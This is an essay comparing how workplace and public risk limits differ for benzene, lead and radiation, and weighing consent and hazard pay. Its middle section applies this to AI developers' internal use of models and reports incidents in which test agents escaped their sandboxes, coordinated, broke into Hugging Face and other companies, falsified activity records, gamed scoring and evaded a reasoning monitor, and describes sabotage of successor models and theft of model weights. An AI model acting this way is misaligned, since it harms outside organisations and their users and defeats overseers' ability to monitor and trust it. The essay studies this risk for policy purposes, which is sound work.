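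David Michaels, an epidemiologist who ran OSHA under President Obama, described the agency's limits as "driven more by economic and technological feasibility than they are by the risk assessments". The journalist Rachel Cernansky quotes him in *America's toxic workplace rules* (2017), an opinion piece that the trade magazine ISHN reprinted. The law contains no principle that workers should bear more risk. If OSHA had found a lower benzene limit feasible, it would have had to adopt it, at least until the remaining risk was no longer significant. The legal tests also don't include extra pay for dangerous work.

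Feasibility explains why workers are allowed more risk better than it justifies it. The cost of protecting people is a reason to accept some risk, but it applies to neighbours too, and EPA may not use cost to allow them more risk than it considers acceptable. Even if the work is valuable enough to continue despite the danger, that does not settle why the employee should bear the risk instead of customers paying more or the company earning less.

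Another common explanation, that workers are healthier than the public, accounts for none of the factor of 16 to 54, because the calculation uses one estimate of risk per microgram for everybody. EPA derived that estimate from men who worked in rubber factories. Neighbours include infants, pregnant women and people who are already ill, and Amanda Hawes, a lawyer who has argued cases over birth defects, told Cernansky that EPA's rules are supposed to protect the most vulnerable people. If children are more sensitive than the factory workers were, EPA's figures understate the danger to them, and the real gap in risk is narrower than the calculated one.

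Vulnerability matters more for other kinds of harm. Benzene also reduces the number of white blood cells. To set a limit for that effect, EPA started from measurements of factory workers in Shanghai, adjusted the result for continuous exposure, and divided it by 300 to reach a level likely to be safe for the public. A factor of 10 within that 300 allows for differences between people. The rest allows for gaps in the evidence, which are unrelated to whether someone is a worker.

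The gap is even wider for lead. OSHA allows 50 micrograms per cubic metre over a shift, while EPA's outdoor standard is 0.15 micrograms. After an adjustment for the air breathed at work and the number of days worked, the worker's limit is still more than 100 times as high. Lead is especially harmful to young children, which is a good reason for a strict outdoor standard. But the average adult's resilience does little to protect workers who are pregnant. Employers must also test lead workers' blood, which provides some protection beyond the air limit.

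For most other chemicals, the age of the limits explains much of the gap. OSHA has limits for about 470 substances. It adopted most of them in 1971, largely from a list that a private association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. These limits deal mainly with immediate effects and take little account of later research on chronic disease. In 1989 OSHA tried to update them all at once, lowering 212 limits and adding 164. A federal appeals court struck down all of these changes in 1992 because OSHA had not shown in enough detail that each new limit would remove a significant risk and be feasible in each affected industry.

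OSHA now calls many of its limits "outdated and inadequate". It lists stricter alternatives and recommends that employers consider using them, because exposures within the legal limits may still be hazardous. ISHN's *Michaels on PELs rule* reports that Michaels said in 2014 that many exposures were "legal, but not safe", and that OSHA had set or updated only about 30 limits since 1971.

Old workplace limits can far exceed guidelines based on toxicity data. *The Scientific Basis of Chemical Safety* (1994), from the advocacy newsletter Rachel's Environment & Health Weekly, reports that New Jersey's health department compared 43 existing and proposed workplace limits with guidelines it had worked out from EPA's toxicity data, and found that the average existing limit was 2,375 times the average guideline. The figure deserves some caution, because a few chemicals with very high limits can dominate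 such an average. It also has little to do with any judgment about workers, because a limit unchanged since 1971 mostly reflects how hard it is to change.

The age of the workplace limit cannot explain the gap in allowed risk for benzene in the same way. OSHA revised that limit in 1987 after fully assessing the risk, and the new limit still left workers with far more risk than EPA allows for people living near sources of benzene.

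Having separate agencies and laws made it easier for the gap to persist, since neither agency had to defend both figures. But this can't explain double standards in general, because a single agency sets both American radiation limits.

### Britain's openly stated gap

Britain expresses the gap between workers and the public directly as a difference in the risk of death. The practice began with nuclear power. In his 1986 report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risks to workers and the public. According to HSE, he thought that public opinion should be the basis for evaluating risk, and that people had too little information to understand how nuclear regulators made their decisions.

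HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry. The framework divides risks into three regions, which HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces to the original nuclear document. HSE normally rules out an activity in the top region whatever its benefits. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In between, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's usual figures for the boundary of the top region are a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

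HSE's figures are per year, while OSHA's 1 in 1,000 covers a whole working life, so HSE's allow much more risk than they first appear to. A worker at the British boundary for 45 years would have about a 4.4 percent chance of dying from the job. However, HSE's figures cover all the risks of a job, including accidents, rather than exposure to a single chemical, and most jobs are far safer than the boundary. The table compares them with the American chemical and radiation figures.

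| Standard | Person | Added lifetime risk, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Benzene at OSHA's limit, on OSHA's 1987 estimate | Worker, 45 years | 10 |
| Benzene at OSHA's limit, on EPA's estimates | Worker, 45 years | 1.5 to 5.5 |
| EPA's usual ceiling for a source of air pollution | Neighbour, 70 years | 0.1 |
| British boundary of tolerable risk | Worker, 45 years | 44 |
| British boundary of tolerable risk | Member of the public, 70 years | 7 |
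| US radiation limit | Worker, 50 years | 125 |
| US radiation limit | Member of the public, 70 years | 3.5 |

A neighbour who received the maximum legal radiation dose for life would face 35 times the risk that EPA usually accepts from an air pollutant, and more than three times the risk that OSHA calls clearly significant for a worker. Actual doses to neighbours are far lower, but the limits evidently are not based on a single view of how much risk each group should bear.

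Britain's tenfold gap matches the ICRP's 1977 comparison of workplace and everyday risks. HSE's figures are judgments and may not be right, but because HSE states them openly, a British worker can see the risk the regulator is prepared to tolerate and argue that it is too high. An American worker who wants to know the same about benzene has to work it out from a limit in parts per million, an old risk estimate and a separate agency's assumptions about breathing.

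### Workers under the 2016 chemicals law

Congress moved towards a common standard in 2016, when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act. The amended law requires EPA to review chemicals in use and restrict those that pose too great a risk. In these reviews, EPA must consider vulnerable groups, which by law include workers. Michaels told Cernansky that this was the first time "that workers will be treated like other populations", though he added that it would happen one chemical at a time and only for certain uses.

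In 2024 EPA banned most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent. Where use may continue, EPA's limit is 2 ppm averaged over eight hours, compared with OSHA's 25 ppm, according to AIHA (2025), an association of industrial hygienists. Workplace air averaging 10 ppm over eight hours would therefore meet OSHA's limit but be five times EPA's.

EPA's limit for methylene chloride is already in force for many employers. It applied outside laboratories after 1 August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Gives Labs Extra Time to Ditch Methylene Chloride Drama*. EPA gave non-federal laboratories another 18 months. They had to begin monitoring by 9 November 2026 and must meet the limit by 8 February 2027.

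The rule's legal position is less secure. Companies and a trade association challenged it in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that in May 2025, three weeks before the hearing, EPA told the court it would no longer defend two of its earlier legal positions. The court had not ruled by mid-2026, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The decision will affect more than this one solvent, because no court had yet ruled on any rule made through the 2016 law's full process, according to the law firm's earlier *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*.

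EPA is also reconsidering its own limits. In December 2024 it set a workplace limit of 0.14 ppm for perchloroethylene, a solvent that factories use to degrease metal. The following summer it asked for comments on whether to change that limit. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer* (2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit paused a lawsuit over the rule in December 2025 so that EPA could revise it, and that EPA told the court in March 2026 that it expected to finish in 2027. EPA has also given companies more time to comply, under a rule that took effect on 28 July 2026, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

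Under the Biden administration, EPA evaluated each chemical as a whole, across all its uses. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a broader proposal, which could affect every future chemical review, to let the agency leave out particular uses and exposures it considers unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk. Workers would lose protection if EPA left out an exposure that later proved harmful, but they could benefit if narrower reviews let the agency finish more of them, since it still has to propose rules for fourteen chemicals. Until it does, workers who handle those chemicals must rely on OSHA's limits, where OSHA has set any.

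## Who can be harmed when a developer uses its own models?

Workplace limits on benzene and radiation protect workers from harm to their own bodies. Staff at an AI company bear some of the risk from the models they use, but in 2026 those models also broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the work.

### From the user's desk to the public

The most likely harms to an internal user are mundane ones. An agent may delete a day's work, leak a private file or give bad advice. At Meta, an engineer used an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent also posted a reply on its own, and its advice was wrong. As a result, according to Bonifield, a technology reporter, Meta employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta said that nobody mishandled any user data, but some of the exposed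 data belonged to users who had no part in the exchange.

The company itself can suffer losses, which also affect staff who never use the model. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI overloaded an internal software service until it failed, and two weeks later they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI paused some of its training to improve security, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

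An agent that can reach the internet can harm outside organisations, including those that do no business with the developer. The public faces rarer but potentially much worse harms, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped design.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public before its release. Testing before sale makes sense for products like cars and toys, by contrast, because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. If the developer also keeps the model secret, METR argues, the public is exposed to this risk without knowing about it or consenting to it.

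### The two routes to harm

Delaney and colleagues describe two dangers, a misbehaving model and a malicious insider, either of which can lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, or theft of the model's weights. In each case they ask about means, motive and opportunity. Means are the skills to do the damage and hide it. Opportunity depends on access and on how closely anyone is watching. A model's motive may be just a tendency left over from training, such as cheating to get a high score, rather than anything resembling malice.

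A model could sabotage its successor. For example, a developer might have an agent write practice tasks for training its next model. If the agent's own training has left it with a goal the developer did not intend, it could write tasks that reward the next model for pursuing the same goal. The agent might succeed if it programs well enough to disguise what its code does and nobody reads most of the tasks. The engineer who started the agent may notice nothing, and the harm would fall on whoever later relies on the new model. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage could build up over time and be hard to detect.

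An insider could cause harm more directly by stealing a model. Suppose a foreign government recruits an employee who has access to the model's weights, perhaps one motivated by ideology or a grievance. The employee has technical skill and can get help from the internal model, and more help if they can use a helpful-only version. If one person can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, the employee can give them to the government. The government can then train away any remaining refusals and run the model without the developer's monitoring. Switching the model off inside the company would not stop the government from using its copy. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that its security did not yet extend to sophisticated insiders.

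A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means, the motive or the opportunity to do harm. The argument that it lacks the means weakens as models improve. The argument that it lacks the opportunity, because of access controls and monitoring, stays reliable for longer if the developer regularly attacks those safeguards to find their weaknesses. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a very capable model with wide access will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because some models behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

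No developer that disclosed an intrusion in 2026 attributed it to a malicious employee. The public therefore has much more evidence about misbehaving models than about insiders, though a company may be slower to discover or publicise a theft by its own staff.

### Why internal use affects later models

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal deployment as "upstream" of release. Companies use their best models to help build the next ones, so decisions about internal use affect which models the public gets and how soon. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said that Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude".

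Their main concern is accountability. When a released product causes trouble, users complain, journalists and researchers investigate, and the company often fixes the problem. Problems with internal use get no such outside scrutiny unless the company chooses to disclose them. Internal models can also change continually, without the fixed versions that customers expect, so there may be no obvious moment to check them again.

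The sabotage path also raises the concern that a later model could inherit a flaw from the model that helped to build it. Testing before release may catch the flaw, but internal models also help to build and run those tests. Internal use can also make later models safer, because staff may find a fault before millions of customers encounter it. The consequences of internal use, good or bad, are larger because it affects later models.

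### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI intended each agent to work offline and, in most cases, alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead exploited flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, exchanged messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

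Most of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and the attack did not raise their scores. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat. Many had already found answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but they kept going because they expected an extra check that OpenAI had not implemented.

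Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, reported the attack to the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The agents also took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

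Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring and published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team received an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems, and it traced the agents to Hugging Face the next day. It told Hugging Face on 21 July, ten days after the agents first broke in.

OpenAI could have noticed much earlier, because in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant the messages were. They closed some of the gaps, and the hacking tests resumed.

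Hugging Face also faced stricter safety filters than the agents that had attacked it. When its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators had to use a freely downloadable model on their own machines instead.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. This is a rare measurement of what product safeguards add, although it covers only one kind of misbehaviour in one test. OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. It estimates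 that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical. A few refused to take part, but more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages well before the attack joined in.

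OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. METR also found that about 7 percent of the agents had falsified parts of their activity records. The falsifications were small experiments, apparently aimed at the automated scorer rather than human overseers, but they matter because investigators depend on such records.

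METR did not accept payment for the work, though OpenAI gave it computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they could not retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how far the break-in went or how well the company responded.

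There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model that had supplied about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents made errors, and METR could not rule out that they had lied. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, including details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says it noted every other important omission, but admits that it took care not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators. It did not examine whether the research model had contributed to later products, for example by generating training data, so it could not determine whether those products inherited any flaws.

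### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone undiscovered since January.

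All four occurred in hacking exercises that an outside company, Irregular, had built. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online, so, unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out.

In one Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that it had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The people harmed therefore probably included the company's users, who were connected to the test only through the company.

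Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. In the roughly one hour it was available, 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials from that company to get further into the company's systems. The model would have reached any organisation that installed the package, and had not selected this company as a target.

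An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the system as real. Anthropic initially found this encouraging. But when Anthropic reran the model from points in the record of that run, the model usually continued the attack, so its stopping may have been luck. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abandon its task.

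In July, Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations it had identified by then. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because the models treated the internet as part of the simulation in their written reasoning. In September it said it had relied too heavily on that reasoning. It had since found that when it edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make the real internet easier to recognise, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that should make it stop, and partly to recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents.

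In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Thirty percent is still high, and Anthropic cautions that models may behave differently in the real world.

The safety filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But one of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks.

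### The Meta and Google cases

On 5 August, Meta confirmed a similar intrusion, in which its Muse Spark model exploited a security flaw at another company during a test. A Meta spokesperson blamed a configuration error by Irregular (Gold, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full account afterwards.

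Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test that Irregular ran, according to a report that software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog. Google confirmed this only in September. Much less is public about the Meta and Google cases than about OpenAI's and Anthropic's, including about what the affected companies knew at the time.

Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from OpenAI's case, in which an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get online. The distinction matters for prevention, because checking a network connection is much easier than containing an agent that can find new flaws, but it makes little difference to the company whose systems the model enters.

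Another incident occurred during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, rather than during internal use. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Such behaviour can therefore affect individuals as well as companies. The institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better in this case. Improved training is one possible explanation, but the models may also have detected that they were being tested.

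### How much should these incidents count?

The intrusions are weaker evidence about routine internal work than their number suggests. They happened in tests where developers had told models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers' versions have. Asking an agent to tidy up some code is very different, and Anthropic considers such intrusions unlikely in ordinary use.

But the problem at OpenAI began before the hacking test. Its agents had been exchanging messages and getting online during training since May. Testing and training are also a normal part of developing AI, and an outside company whose data an agent steals is harmed just as much if the theft happens during a test.

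The known damage was modest. Nobody was injured, and no company reported lasting disruption. The damage stayed modest partly because of other people's precautions or chance. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion there, and the public repository's automatic security system removed the Mythos 5 package. Some victims may still be unaware of an intrusion, as the victims in Anthropic's case were until Anthropic told them.

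A better argument for looser internal rules is that released models reach far more people, including anonymous users who want to do harm. Suppose one conversation in a million leads to serious harm. A product with 100 million conversations a day would cause 100 cases daily, while 10,000 employees having 100 conversations each per day would cause one. For harms that arise in a single conversation, such as dangerous advice, the public version needs more protection. Delaney and colleagues also judge that outsiders would find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and perhaps harder. They suggest assessing internal use by the risk it adds to what public models already create. By that measure, an internal model adds little risk if it is no more capable than its released counterpart and has the same safeguards and access.

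Counting conversations is less useful for agents. They needed only about 700 conversations to break into Hugging Face, and an agent published the malicious package in a single conversation.

Wide release also produces evidence about a model's safety that internal use cannot produce. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It did not know that an early version had broken into outside systems in January, because Anthropic had not yet found out. That intrusion was far from catastrophic and does not refute METR's conclusion, but it shows that a lack of known incidents may be weak evidence of safety when only the developer can observe the model.

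### A worker's dose or a release beyond the fence?

| Who bears the risk | Example | Closest industrial comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Internal user | Bad advice, lost work | A worker's dose |
| Company and its other staff | Failed internal service, delayed research | An accident inside the plant |
| Outside organisations and their users | The break-in at Hugging Face | A release beyond the fence |
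| Customers of later models | A flaw that an internal model passes on | A defect in the factory's product |
| Public at large | Theft of a model, help with a weapon | A release with no clear boundary |

The risks to the user most resemble a radiation worker's dose, because they arise from the user's job and the employer can explain and track them. The company's losses are largely its own concern, but colleagues who don't use the model are more like a nuclear plant's secretaries than its radiation workers.

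The intrusions reached outsiders, as a chemical leak can reach people beyond a plant's fence, but they are harder to plan for. A plant's operator can find out who lives nearby, and wind dilutes benzene before it reaches them. Distance doesn't protect anyone from an agent on the internet, and a stolen model is as capable on the other side of the world as it was inside the company. Nobody at Anthropic could have known in advance that the security company needed protection.

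If an internal model introduced a flaw into a later model, the flaw would reach customers through a product they chose to use. Limits for workers and neighbours do not address that kind of harm, and the customers might not know that an internal model had caused it.

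## Can consent and pay justify weaker protection?

Workers usually choose their jobs and are paid for them, while a plant's neighbours have not agreed to its emissions and are not paid to breathe them. This is probably the most familiar defence of weaker protection for workers. However, American officials did not cite extra pay when they explained the radiation limits, and the legal tests for workplace chemicals do not include it either.

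In *Worker/Public Protection*, Derr, Goble and colleagues (1981) found that workers had weaker protection than the public in a significant share of existing technologies, under many kinds of economic and political systems. They identified four justifications: utility, ability, consent and compensation. The utility argument is that society gains more overall if workers may bear more risk, for instance because cleaning factory air to the outdoor standard would cost too much. The ability argument is that workers can cope with a hazard better than the public because they are healthy adults or have had training. The consent argument is that workers agreed to the risk, and the compensation argument is that they receive something in return.

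Utility alone cannot justify weaker protection for workers than for neighbours, because the cost of protection counts for both. Workers' ability to handle risk can justify a difference, but only to the extent that selection, training and monitoring reduce harm. If the arguments from consent and compensation hold, they would justify a difference even for workers who are no healthier or better trained than anyone else.

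### The argument from consent and pay

People may accept risks to themselves that it would be wrong for others to impose on them, as a climber does in choosing a dangerous route. The argument from consent applies this to work, but it depends on whether workers in fact know the dangers of their jobs and could reasonably turn those jobs down. If both are true, an employer may expose a willing worker to more risk than an unwilling neighbour.

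In the compensation argument, risk is a drawback of the job, like long hours or night shifts, and an employer treats the worker fairly if the wage makes up for it by the worker's own estimate. Economists call the extra pay that should go with a riskier job a compensating wage differential. The arguments from consent and compensation support each other. Workers who hold out for more money evidently know something about the danger, and the money is better evidence of a fair bargain if they were free to refuse the offer.

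The theory goes back to Adam Smith, who thought that wages vary with the hardship of the work, so that the overall advantages of different jobs tend to even out. Shrader-Frechette (2001) sets out the theory's predictions in *Workplace Pollution* before criticising the theory. An employer with a dangerous workplace will be short of staff unless it pays more, and workers will leave hazardous jobs more often than safe ones. The employer also has a reason to invest in safety even where no regulator requires it, because safer work would let it pay less.

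The philosopher Shrader-Frechette names the risk theorist Chauncey Starr and the economist Kip Viscusi as leading defenders of this view. They hold that workers trade some safety for higher wages, and that society may regulate such voluntary risks less strictly than risks people have not chosen. Some critics reply that paying people to endanger themselves at work is little different from murder for hire. This comparison goes too far, because an employer doesn't aim to kill anyone and the worker can benefit from the arrangement. It is harder to say whether workers really make such a trade.

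### How large is hazard pay?

Shrader-Frechette reports that Starr and Viscusi claim the risk of an occupation is proportional to the cube of its wages. By that formula, a job that pays twice as much is eight times as dangerous, and a job with ten times the risk pays about 2.2 times as much. The formula can't be measuring hazard pay alone, because surgeons earn more than loggers, whose work is far more dangerous. Opponents of the theory point out that wages also depend on training, physical strength and how many people are available to do the job.

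Defenders can reply that the fair comparison is between similar workers. Economists now usually estimate hazard pay by comparing jobs that differ in danger while controlling for education, experience and other factors. They express the result as the extra pay per expected death. If 10,000 workers each earn $1,000 more for accepting an added 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, on average one of them will die and the group will receive $10 million in extra pay. American estimates are often around $10 million per expected death, which is also close to what the US nuclear regulator's draft guidance would have employers spend to prevent one fatal cancer.

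The two approaches give very different answers. If a job with a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 pays $50,000, the cube formula predicts a wage of about $108,000 for a job with a risk of 1 in 10,000. At $10 million per expected death, the added risk is worth only $900 a year.

Hazard pay also varies by country. Shrader-Frechette cites a 1991 study in which Australian workers received nearly three times as much extra pay as Americans for the risk of a fatal injury. She also reports that German limits on workplace chemicals were often a tenth of the American limits or lower, though German industry faced many of the same problems. American workers therefore seem to have been paid less for risk than Australians and protected less from chemicals than Germans. These figures are old. Different attitudes to danger may explain some of the differences between countries, but so may workers' bargaining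 power.

A pay premium that is correct on average may still be wrong for most workers. The nuclear regulator's figure of $5,200 for preventing 10 mSv is meant for decisions about protective measures, but it gives a rough idea of full compensation. A worker who received 5 mSv in a year would be due about $2,600, and one who received the legal maximum of 50 mSv would be due about $26,000. An employer who paid both the same premium would compensate at most one of them correctly.

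The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that its 1991 rules aimed to make a worker's risk of dying from radiation-induced cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in industries without radiation. It did not base the worker limit on hazard pay. If the rules succeeded, radiation workers would be due about as much hazard pay as workers in those industries, and the amount would depend on whether those other workers had struck a fair bargain.

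### Workers with little information or choice

Shrader-Frechette argues that Smith's theory assumes workers know the hazards and have meaningful alternatives, and that these assumptions often fail. Dangerous jobs often go to people with little schooling and few other options. These workers are in a weak position to demand extra pay, so the people who bear the most risk may receive the least for it.

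Defenders of hazard pay agree that workers' ignorance of the risks is a problem and often propose educating them. Shrader-Frechette answers that a perfectly informed worker may still have had to take the job. Her example is coal mining in Appalachia, a poor mountain region of the eastern United States. Absentee corporations controlled the jobs there and 80 percent of the land and mineral rights. People who didn't want to mine generally had to move away. She argues that even if mining companies had paid generously and explained every danger, many miners would hardly have chosen the work voluntarily.

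One reply is that not every miner needs an alternative, because if enough workers can leave, an employer has to raise wages even for those who stay. That could work in a city with many employers, but it would work much less well where one company owns the mine and most other workplaces.

Banning a dangerous job takes away an option from someone who already has few, which is a good reason to be careful about outright bans. But safety limits usually change a job's conditions without abolishing it, and where one employer dominates, some of the cost may come out of profits. The terms of a job can also be unfair even if the worker would be worse off unemployed.

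Workers can also receive poor information. Shrader-Frechette quotes Viscusi's admission, in a 1983 book, that few firms made a comprehensive effort to inform workers about risks and that none told them their average yearly risk of death. Firms most often told workers that people were safer at work than at home. This may have been true on average, but homes contain infants and the very old, and the average job is much safer than mining.

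Her main case is the US Department of Energy (DOE), whose nuclear weapons plants and laboratories had about 600,000 current and former workers. At the Mound plant in Ohio, between 1991 and 1994, a contractor left unanalysed the samples that would have shown workers' internal contamination, while the workers cleaned up dangerous material without knowing which radioactive substances they were likely to meet. When the contractor analysed the samples, 15 of 31 workers tested positive for actinium-227, and it kept this from DOE for another nine months. This happened even though DOE's workers might be expected to be well informed, since they worked for a rich government and about a sixth of them belonged to a union.

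Records were unreliable elsewhere too. DOE admitted that it had often recorded unknown doses as zero. Contractors applied "correction factors" to workers' radiation badge readings, some so large that the recorded dose was negative. Officials also admitted that workers who pointed out safety problems had faced threats to their jobs and security clearances.

The case shows that a worker with a union and a government-funded job can still lack the information that consent requires. If the employer has not measured the worker's dose, they can't agree on pay that reflects it. A secretive weapons programme is not typical, though, so the case can't show how often ordinary employers mislead their staff.

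Congress set up a compensation programme for these workers in 2000, and President Clinton promised that officials would assume the maximum dose where records were missing. Unlike hazard pay, this compensation helps people who are already ill, and it can't show that they accepted the danger when they took the job. Such compensation also doesn't have to be limited to workers. New Zealand adopted a state scheme in 1972 that covers all accident victims, whether or not the accident happened at work.

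Shrader-Frechette concludes that consent and compensation make a questionable practice less bad but do not by themselves justify a double standard. She compares the double standard to nontherapeutic experiments on people, which she considers wrong even if the subjects agree and are paid. This comparison is not very convincing for small added risks in ordinary jobs. Her comparison with medicine, where a doctor must inform a patient before treatment, is stronger. She says the case for hazard pay would be much stronger if the law tried to guarantee similar conditions at work. Most of her objections are therefore to the conditions in which workers usually consent, so they apply less to people who are well informed and can easily leave.

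### Greater exposure and greater risk

Some of the gap between exposure limits for workers and the public needs no moral defence. Persson (2008), in *Occupational and non-occupational health risks*, distinguishes between allowing workers more exposure and allowing them more risk. With benzene, part of the gap between workers and neighbours arises only because workers breathe the factory's air for less of their lives. A calculation is enough to justify that part, because it doesn't put workers at greater risk. The rest of the gap is a difference in risk, and Persson thinks a moral argument is most needed there.

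Persson also argues that the reasons for allowing greater risk apply to certain activities, not to employment or occupation as such. If a firefighter may enter a burning building because someone is trapped inside, an unpaid volunteer has the same reason to go in, but a payroll clerk at the fire station does not. The radiation rules partly follow this pattern, since family members caring for a patient treated with radioactive drugs may exceed the usual dose limit for the public, while a secretary at a nuclear plant ordinarily may not.

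For AI, this means that working at a developer does not in itself justify weaker safeguards. A tester checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon may need a version that doesn't refuse, but a programmer using the same model to tidy up code does not, even if both have signed the same contract and earn the same salary.

### Limits for the unborn child

A pregnant radiation worker may accept a dose to her own body, but the same radiation can also reach the embryo or fetus, which cannot consent. The ICRP treats the unborn child's exposure as public exposure, even though it happens at work. Once the worker has told her employer that she is pregnant, her working conditions should limit the additional dose to the unborn child to about 1 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy. OSHA's *Ionizing Radiation* lists this limit beside the ICRP's public limit of 1 mSv a year.

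American law is less strict. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dose equivalent to an embryo/fetus* (1991) limits the unborn child's dose to 5 mSv over the whole pregnancy once the worker has declared it. That is a tenth of the worker's own yearly limit, but well above the public's. The employer must also try to avoid large variations from month to month. If the unborn child has already received more than 4.5 mSv when the worker declares her pregnancy, the employer may allow only another 0.5 mSv.

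Sources differ on why the limit for the unborn child is lower. Casal, in a paper on the European ALARA Network's website, attributes the ICRP's stricter advice to its decision to classify the unborn child as a member of the public, and says there was no new scientific evidence of a higher risk. A radiation guide from Iowa State University attributes the American limit to the greater susceptibility of the embryo and fetus. The two reasons are compatible, but greater susceptibility would call for a lower limit even if everyone exposed had agreed. Under the ICRP's approach, the worker's acceptance of her own dose doesn't extend to the unborn child.

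The size of the limits doesn't answer the question. The ICRP's figure fits its classification well. The American figure differs from today's public limit but matches the 5 mSv a year that the ICRP recommended for the public until 1985.

The ICRP has also changed its position on how rigid the limit should be. According to Casal, it thought that people had read its 1990 advice too restrictively, and later asked only for working conditions that made a dose above 1 mSv unlikely. The 2007 advice, quoted in *Radiation Protection of a Pregnant Worker, the Embryo and Fetus* (Hamada, 2017), is that conditions should "ensure" that the dose stays below about 1 mSv. The ICRP does not want employers to bar pregnant women from radiation work or from areas with radiation, but it asks for conditions that make accidental doses extremely unlikely. It also strongly advises pregnant women against taking part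 in emergency work that involves high doses.

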